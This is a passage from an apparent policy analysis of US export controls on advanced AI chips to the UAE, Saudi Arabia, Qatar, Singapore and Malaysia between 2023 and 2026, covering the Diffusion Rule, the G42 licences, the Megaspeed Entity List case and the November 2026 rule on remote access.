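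The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and 17 in the middle. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, immediately objected that sales to EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A quota for Austria was hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, because goods can move freely from Germany to Austria. Nvidia argued that the rule would drive buyers to foreign competitors. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, notes that the rule posed various obstacles for them.

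On 13 May 2025, two days before most compliance deadlines, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The regulations remained in place for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during this period which parts were still valid. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and confirmed that it had never enforced it. Even without the Diffusion Rule, the Gulf states were still subject to the 2023 licence requirement.

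### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. It had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and invested in Chinese firms. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings. G42 had a strong incentive to cut these ties, since it needed Nvidia's chips and a congressional committee chairman had asked the Commerce Department to consider putting it on the Entity List.

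In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Despite its name, the agreement was a contract between the companies, in which G42 promised to follow rules on the security and responsible use of the technology. Swedish companies had made comparable promises in the Letters of Assurance after 1967, but to the American authorities. Microsoft supervised G42's compliance while owning part of the company, so it had good access to information but less reason to report a problem.

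Microsoft received the first large licences. It reported in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of far fewer but much more powerful GB300 chips.

G42's own purchases took longer. In August 2026, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reported that the State Department had hinted at continuing concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE. The article suggested that G42's reported ties to Huawei might be one reason. Lawmakers also repeated warnings from American intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with China. It is much harder for a company to prove that no relationship remains than to remove Huawei servers,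 which it can do in a few months.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, as his administration was abandoning the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, he said the United States and the UAE had agreed on a path for the UAE to buy some of the most advanced American AI chips, KVIA reported. The two countries also planned a five-gigawatt data centre campus on a ten-square-mile site. G42 is leading its design and construction, with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

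The agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and the rest would go mainly to American companies operating in the UAE. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes G42's share as vastly more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. This is clearly true of the rule's ordinary cap of 50,000 chips, which G42 could exceed in its first year. The gap would have been smaller if G42 had won approval as a national operator, since the limit would then have been 320,000 chips, close to the 300,000 G42 could receive over three years. However, the newer chips are much more powerful.

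In return the UAE promised to invest in American data centres on a matching scale. AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* reported that Peng Xiao repeated the promise when G42 received its first export approval. The company would also run its chips inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", security and compliance procedures that it had designed itself under Commerce Department guidelines. The buyer would therefore be the first to check its own compliance, as in Finland, where the Confederation of Finnish Industries had screened its members' exports.

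In November 2025, half a year after the announcement, Commerce authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, a state-owned Saudi company. Just Security calculates that this was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and a Humain press release had mentioned 600,000 over three years.

Commerce attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the licences. According to Just Security, it also held them back until it had pressed the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. The United States had frozen Finnish licences in 1986 to obtain better control of technology, but in 2025 it delayed licences partly to obtain investment. A government that delivers the investment may reasonably feel that it has done what was required.

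### The UAE's new status

On 10 July 2026 the United States removed most of these obstacles at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took the UAE off the missile-technology list and the chemical and biological weapons list, and moved it into Country Group A:5, which includes most NATO members, Switzerland and Austria. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes this as odd, because the UAE belongs to none of the four international export control regimes.

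The change did not open the whole country to advanced chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted listed buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive chips, many military items and some commercial satellites without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries, can receive the same range of goods for use in the UAE.
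- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 can receive chips but not the military items. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS did not mention a role for the Defense Department in these decisions, although the department had gained a say over sales to selected non-communist countries in 1985. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

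Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new rule sets no limit on the number of chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the decision on the grounds that the UAE was a Major Defense Partner, had supported Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), was committed to preventing diversion, and had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connected the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. After passing an export control law in 2007, the UAE had hesitated to enforce it strictly, partly because it did not want to appear to side against Iran. By 2026 it had little neutrality left to protect, because Iranian missiles were hitting its territory.

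The same reasons make it hard to tell how much the UAE's export controls contributed to the upgrade. BIS called the country a regional leader in strategic trade controls but published no figures on inspections, seizures or prosecutions. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, as it did in 2010, and works with the local authorities to watch for illicit buyers. That may be enough to check whether servers are still in a few large data centres, but one officer cannot find out what thousands of customers run on them.

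Critics questioned the motives behind the decision. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Just Security also points to a half-billion-dollar stake that the UAE's national security adviser bought in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The purchase preceded the November 2025 licences, but this does not prove a connection, and the war gave the administration a substantial separate reason for its decision. Even so, a later administration or Congress could readily cite the payments as a reason to reverse it.

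Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, rejected some of the criticism as "inaccurate". He argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### Remote access after July 2026

The strongest security objection concerned Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, which the United States had limited through conditions in individual export licences. Just Security pointed out in August that those conditions no longer applied to new chips once G42 and the American companies needed no licence.

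The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data centre anywhere in the world to get a licence before it uses advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. G42's approved status does not exempt it, because BIS put the restriction in the part of its regulations that covers end uses, and it had stated in July that approved Emirati buyers must still obey that part.

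BIS can also downgrade a country that tolerates evasion, so the UAE could lose its new status. BIS made a similar threat in 2007, when it proposed a category for destinations of diversion concern. The threat may be less credible now, because a downgrade would also hurt American companies with data centres in the UAE.

The November rule put the licence requirement for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which BIS had continued to enforce, back into the regulations. Buyers in both countries still need a licence for advanced chips, and the United States can attach conditions to each one.

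### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which manages much of the state's wealth, owns Humain. The company launched in May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in the kingdom, and announced large purchases from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD during his visit. The Trump administration also said it had secured Saudi investment in American data centres. Humain received the same authorisation as G42 in November 2025, but Saudi Arabia did not receive the July 2026 upgrade.

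In October 2026, Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At the ratio Just Security used for the earlier licences, 84 megawatts would hold about 29,000 chips. If the American customer takes its full share, about 12,000 would be left for Humain and its other clients. The 84 megawatts are what Humain plans to install, since an agreement with Nvidia is not an export licence.

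Qatar reached its own agreement on 23 November 2026. The United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a presidential order substituted for "AI" in official documents.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American companies' data centres in Qatar. QAI's share is therefore a third, compared with the fifth reported for G42 in 2025.

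The agreement sets rules on physical and remote access and requires operators to verify who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance. The department presented the deal as a follow-up to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including Qatari investment in the United States. In the same week, the two governments signed an agreement and a memorandum on AI and critical minerals, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026).

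Qatar's terms are closer to CoCom's practice than the UAE's. The United States approves Qatar's purchases up to a ceiling over about two years, and can slow them if it finds a problem. It gave the UAE most of the benefits at once, although G42's approval has an expiry date.

### Chips promised and chips delivered

Far fewer chips had reached the Gulf by the summer of 2026 than the announcements suggested. Humain received at least some of its Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly used them. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first batch of chips under the 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the announcement. Nobody has published the size of that batch. Microsoft's figures for its own data centres remain the clearest public count of chips in the UAE.

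Since July, there has been no licence total to compare with deliveries of chips bought by G42 and the listed American companies. The United States had only undertaken to issue authorisations for Qatar's 300,000 chips, and at the start of December that undertaking was less than two weeks old.

Gulf data centres faced Iranian attacks as well as slow licensing. Drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Abu Dhabi campus in a video. Just Security reported in August that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March and that missiles had just struck the company's Bahrain sites again. Satellite images still showed construction continuing at the Abu Dhabi campus.

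The war also weakened the commercial case for building there. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security's analysts modelled the effect of a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs excluding the computing equipment, and annual war insurance of 0.5 percent of the capital invested. On these fairly cautious assumptions, an Emirati data centre would probably earn less than an American one. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though as a chip seller it had a commercial reason to say so.

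### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first participants. Qatar and the UAE signed the group's declaration in January 2026.

The group has no agreed embargo list, and its declaration gives members no right to American chips. After signing, Qatar waited ten months for its chip agreement and the UAE waited six months for its new status. BIS did not mention the group among its reasons for granting that status. For the Gulf governments, membership seems to have mattered mainly as a public sign of which side they had chosen, which Sweden and Switzerland had worked hard to avoid giving in 1951.

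### Influence and Chinese competition

Supporters of the deals argue that refusing to sell chips would have handed the Gulf to China. The American Security Project holds that the US had already given up influence over the region's AI sector through broad export controls, and that Beijing could use Chinese systems there for surveillance. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* describes the policy as a high-risk gamble that American companies' revenue and innovation will outweigh the greater risk of technology reaching adversaries. It does not endorse either administration's approach.

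Some evidence supports the concern about Chinese competition, since Chinese suppliers did enter the Gulf market after 2023. But they could offer software and services much more easily than chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would probably sell most of them in China. The UAE's reported annual allowance alone was two and a half times Huawei's maximum output. China was a real competitor for influence in the Gulf, but it could not yet have replaced American chips on the scale these governments wanted.

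A better argument is that American companies would operate many of the chips. They were to receive about four-fifths of the UAE's chips under the 2025 agreement and may receive up to two-thirds of Qatar's. These companies are subject to American courts and have far more to lose than a shell company in Dubai. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued in 2025 that smuggling was unlikely because the servers stand in racks weighing about two tons, and an inspector could visit a data centre and count them.

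Counting racks works well against resale from a large data centre, but it does not show anything about remote use. The American operators can check their customers, but they also earn money from them. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for the United States to formalise governance and oversight and to fit the separate Gulf deals into one international framework. The Qatari agreement and the November rule were steps towards this, but the UAE's exemption from licensing was not.

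### Computing power abroad

The deals also put a large amount of computing power outside the United States. Before the agreements of May 2025, *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argued that the United States had freed itself from dependence on the region's oil and should not come to depend on it for AI. A chip in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati law and depends on Emirati electricity, whoever owns it. If American companies relied on such chips, the UAE could gain influence over those companies in a dispute.

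BIS replied in its July rule that the exemption would not compromise construction in the United States, and the UAE has promised matching investment there. If the UAE keeps its promise, every new data centre in Abu Dhabi should bring one of similar size to America. That answers the fear that the Gulf will take projects away from the United States, but it does not remove the dependence on data centres in the Gulf. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres made the danger of that dependence much more concrete than it was in 2025.

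Gulf governments may also misuse the technology, even if they keep it from China. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that they could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. The rules on Chinese customers do little to prevent this, and UAE government agencies are among the buyers that need no licence.

Just Security's main complaint is that the United States asked for too little. It found no new Emirati security commitments in the July decision and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. That would give Washington more authority over it, and the expiry date in April 2027 puts some pressure on the company to follow through. The administration also benefited from the UAE's investments and its help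 in the war, though these did not improve export controls. But the decision left American officials with fewer benefits to offer later, and Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment.

### CoCom as a model

In *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University proposed a successor to CoCom. Countries that produce advanced technology would coordinate their controls for purposes beyond the non-proliferation aims of the existing regimes. The proposal deals mainly with producers and gives less guidance on buyers such as the UAE, which have no comparable chips of their own to withhold.

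CoCom's dealings with non-members are more relevant to those buyers. The United States could release benefits in steps, as its negotiators did in the 1980s, and tie each increase in chips for the Gulf to evidence that controls are working, such as customer checks audited by BIS. Qatar's ceiling leaves room for this stepped approach. For the UAE, the next obvious occasion to use it would be G42's application to stay on the list after April 2027, unless the company has become American by then.

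## 2023–2026: Singapore, Malaysia and the resale of AI chips to China

When BIS extended its chip licence requirements to the Gulf states in 2023, it left out Singapore and Malaysia. For the next three years, most companies in both countries could import Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. The main exception was companies with a Chinese parent, which needed a licence wherever they operated. The Diffusion Rule would have capped both countries' imports, but BIS never enforced it.

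Data centres multiplied, especially in Malaysia. By November 2026, Malaysia had more than half of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. Much of the demand came from Chinese companies, which could not buy the same chips at home.

### Invoices, smuggling and rental

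Three kinds of business are easy to confuse. Nvidia bills customers in Singapore for chips that it ships straight to other countries. Smugglers buy chips in Southeast Asia and send them to China. Malaysian data centres keep their chips in Malaysia and rent out the computing power, which they could lawfully rent to Chinese customers until November 2026.

Nvidia's billings to Singapore are the largest of the figures but the weakest evidence of wrongdoing. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed about $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, to customers with a billing address in Singapore. It explained that customers centralise their invoicing there, and that goods shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of its revenue. The Singapore government put physical deliveries at about 1 percent.

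As accounting figures, these are more reliable than any estimate of smuggling, but they don't rule smuggling out. Two percent of Nvidia's revenue that year was $2.6 billion, enough to buy tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia's records also cover a chip only as far as its first destination, often a server factory, and don't show where the finished server goes.

Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because they had to work from press investigations and other public evidence, then judge how much smuggling had escaped notice. It also covers every route into China, not only those through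 Singapore and Malaysia.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened its controls that spring. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. If a smuggled chip cost $50,000, a figure assumed here for illustration, $1 billion would have bought 20,000 chips. At that rate, 80,000 chips would reach China in a year, which is well within Grunewald and Fist's range. But the $1 billion is a minimum, and the three months were unusual because buyers may have rushed to replace chips they could no longer get legally.

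Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports the best available figure for rented chips, an industry guess that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nobody outside the companies can check this because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose who uses them. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to no more than 49 percent of their services. A share of about half across the industry is therefore plausible, though the limit applies only to Nvidia's partners.

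Half of 1.4 gigawatts, or 700 megawatts, could run about 245,000 Blackwell chips at the ratio Just Security used for the Gulf licences (35,000 chips for every 100 megawatts). The real number is probably much lower, because data centres also run older chips and ordinary servers for shopping, video and office software. Still, Chinese companies may have got as much computing power by renting chips in Malaysia as by smuggling them into China.

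As in the Gulf, customs checks and server counts do not reveal who is renting the chips.

### Singapore: charging the lie to the supplier

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would ultimately use the equipment. The case involved servers worth about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said the next month that the servers came from the American companies Dell and Supermicro, probably contained Nvidia chips, and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

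The prosecutors did not charge the men with breaking export controls. Singapore's 2002 law on strategic goods follows control lists that many countries have agreed on, which do not include the American limits on AI chips. The government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. It also says it will not let companies use their connection with Singapore to evade such controls, and expects them to be open with their suppliers.

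Fraud law let Singapore act on both parts of this position. Lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime in Singapore, whether or not Singapore recognises the American rule that required the supplier to ask. Finland's Supreme Court, by contrast, overturned two businessmen's treason convictions in 1991 because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules.

The import certificates of the 1950s had similarly made the buyer's promise binding in the buyer's own country. But a fraud charge requires that someone was deceived. If a supplier asks no questions or is part of the scheme, a reseller can send servers on to China without deceiving anyone. Prosecutors also need evidence of what the buyer told the supplier and what happened to the goods, and much of it is likely to be abroad.

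### Malaysia: a permit to leave but none to enter

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The trade ministry used the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which allows it to control goods that are not on its list if they might be misused. Anyone planning such a shipment had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Teoh notes that the government acted after allegations of chip smuggling earlier that year, including the Singapore case.

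The permit put an American restriction into Malaysian law, which Singapore had avoided doing. Under it, customs officers can hold a crate of servers without proof that the buyer is building weapons, which removes one of the obstacles that diplomats in Malaysia had described a decade earlier. The permit also covers cargo that only passes through Malaysia.

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, however, so the ministry had no list of the chips that had entered the country or the companies that had bought them. Officials could refuse a permit to a trader who applied, but they could not tell when chips had left without one. Sweden's defence procurement agency avoided this problem in the 1980s because its inspections began at import.

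In October 2025, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia agreed to cooperate with the United States on export controls and not to let its companies undermine American controls. In return, the United States exempted some Malaysian goods from its new tariffs. The agreement combined trade policy with security controls. American officials visiting Southeast Asia in 1986 had bewildered their hosts by insisting that they handled the two separately.

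The bargain lost much of its basis in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the emergency powers act that Trump had used. Malaysia no longer needed the agreement to protect it from those tariffs, which left the agreement's future in doubt. The president could still tax imports, including semiconductors, under other powers, so Malaysia still had a reason to keep Washington satisfied. The export permit did not depend on the agreement, because Malaysia had introduced the permit under its own law three months before it.

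### Megaspeed and the limits of a shared inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, used Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in the region. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export control violations, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. The Commerce and Justice departments described the inquiry in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises.

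In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, Commerce agents inspected a site with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of 24 November 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges against the company.

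Five days before the American statement, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in their own 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and several other companies, as Teoh reports. The two accounts are compatible, since American agents could have joined an inspection in Singapore and still withheld the sales records or intelligence that Singapore's investigators needed. The Justice Department might also have had a legitimate reason to protect evidence for a criminal case.

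Both governments were answering criticism at the time, so each had an interest in showing that it had done its part. But the Emirati officer in charge of interceptions had made much the same complaint in 2008 about cargo his men had stopped at American request. A hub that acts on American information can do little once that information stops, especially if, like Singapore, it must prove fraud in its own courts.

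On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It listed them as follows:

- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd., Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. and Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited.
- **Malaysia:** MSFusion Sdn. Bhd., Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd and PT Megaspeed International.
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd.

Hürriyet Daily News counts only two Malaysian firms. It probably leaves out PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company.

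BIS will by default refuse licences to send these companies any item covered by American export rules, however ordinary. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not find that a diversion had occurred or identify any chips that had reached an unauthorised user. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed had routed restricted chips to buyers in China, but those suspicions are part of the investigation. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business, and it has hired outside lawyers to look into them.

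Apex is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to press reports cited by Bot Mutiny, although BIS named no parent in its rule. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights. If Apex belongs to Alibaba, it already needed a licence for advanced chips under the 2023 rule on companies with Chinese parents. The listing extends that requirement to all other American items.

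A committee of officials from several departments can list a company without advance notice and without proving anything in court. This low standard of proof lets BIS act before the chips are gone, but it also makes a listing poor evidence of how much smuggling has taken place, and an innocent company could suffer serious harm.

BIS did not list Megaspeed until 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The listing prevents the company from buying American technology from other suppliers and serves as a warning to landlords and lenders. But it does not recover any chips that Megaspeed had already bought.

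Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that investigations into Megaspeed and discussions with the American authorities were continuing. He said he did not want companies to use Singapore as a "conduit" for getting around American controls. His statement went no further than his government's 2025 position, and he did not promise to enforce the American rules.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

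A few days before listing Megaspeed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had changed the rules for the whole region. It issued its rule on remote access as an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comments. The rule came into force on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS does not usually credit others with writing its regulations.

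Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore go on equipping a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor's purchases would require.

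This is close to the category for "destinations of diversion concern" that BIS proposed in 2007, apparently with the UAE in mind, and never used. By November 2026 most buyers in Singapore needed chip licences, despite the country's early participation in Pax Silica, while the leading Emirati buyers no longer did. The UAE's better treatment owed a good deal to investment and military cooperation, so it is weak evidence of which country had the better controls.

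**Rented computing power.** Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. Under this interpretation, a company that could not legally receive a chip in Beijing could legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. The interpretation made sense when cloud computing mostly meant storage and office software, but it weakened the chip controls much more once customers could rent computing power to train AI models.

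Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), a measure the Diffusion Rule also used. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or a few hundred of its newer Blackwell chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order 1,700 H100s, more than twice as many, before any counted towards its country's cap.

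The threshold is well below what a company needs to train a leading model. BIS presumably set it low to stop customers from assembling a large cluster from several medium-sized ones. For the same reason, BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility.

A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but much better for running a finished model, where each group of chips can answer users separately. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how BIS applies it to customers who split their rentals this way. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up chips as the main points on which companies should comment.

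BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shops and social media companies show their users, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. But the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. An operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer's programs do. India's Cray supercomputer presented the same difficulty in the 1980s.

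**Chips already abroad.** The owner or operator of an existing data centre also needs a licence if it begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export of the chips. A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies at that level before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Restrictions on future chip deliveries should matter a lot to operators that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive, and less to those that do not plan to expand.

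BIS will consider applications for remote access case by case, without the presumption of refusal that applies to Megaspeed, so some Chinese customers may be able to remain customers. BIS also made assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier data centre projects with Chinese users, but Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable. Given what the agency said in 2009 and 2014, an operator that rented out chips openly before November 2026 would have a good defence.

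The control still applies when foreign manufacturers build American chips into their own products. For many other goods, BIS gives up jurisdiction when American parts make up only a small share of a foreign product's value. It makes no such exception here, so a server assembled in Malaysia is covered because of the chips inside it. Swedish manufacturers once tried to avoid American parts altogether, and a data centre could in principle do the same by using Huawei's chips, but these were scarce and less energy-efficient.

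A third part of the rule concerns companies that design advanced chips and pay a factory such as TSMC's to make them. The factory must presume that such a chip is a restricted AI chip unless someone can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to show this for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips. Since 19 November those countries have included Malaysia and Singapore, which both want to move from assembling chips to designing them. The rule therefore affects the chips they hope to design as well as those they import, and governments outside CoCom had always found controls on their own products the hardest to accept.

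### Restoring the older licence requirements

BIS used the same rule to rescind the Diffusion Rule. In 2023 the agency had required licences for advanced chips going to three groups of countries: D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (the missile-technology group, which included the Gulf states) and D:5 (countries under arms embargoes). The Diffusion Rule replaced this list with a single worldwide requirement. Deleting only that requirement would have left nothing in its place for China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, so BIS restored the 2023 requirements and added the five new countries to them.

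After May 2025 it was unclear which older requirements were still valid, including the license requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that this requirement had never lapsed, which ended the ambiguity, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire advanced chips.

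BIS maintained that it was only clarifying a requirement in force since 2023, which may be legally correct. But a Malaysian distributor reading the regulations in good faith that year could have concluded otherwise, and it is hard to ask a foreign government to help enforce rules that American lawyers interpreted differently.

### How Malaysia responded

The Malaysian government was defensive at first. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. It said that visits to the data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine, and that it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country and, if so, whether lawfully.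 Anwar said the same day that there was no indication that any had left.

Malaysia accepted the American rule within days, saying on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on 17 November that Singapore was still reviewing the rule.

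After the Entity List additions, Malaysia's investment agency prepared a notice to data centre operators. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes it as an order to the operators of 117 approved projects not to host the seven companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them, but the trade ministry used the word "advising". An American listing does not bind Malaysian data centre operators under Malaysian law, so advice may have been all the agency could give at short notice. Most operators had reason to follow it anyway, because they depended on American chips and on banks that were already nervous.

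The banks had reacted before BIS published anything. On 13 November, banking executives told Teoh that lenders had halted about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres and expected delays of up to six months while they waited for Washington. One executive said no lender would deal with a company once the United States began to investigate it. YTL Power, whose group runs data centres as an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value that week, or 5.5 billion ringgit, as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed.

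These early figures come from people with money at stake, several of whom would not give their names. Part of the reaction may fade now that the rule is public. But data centres had become very important to Malaysia, accounting for 95.8 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first half of 2026, almost 44 percent of the total, compared with 0.4 percent in 2021. Many companies that nobody had accused of anything feared becoming an American target, as Swiss industrialists had in 1950.

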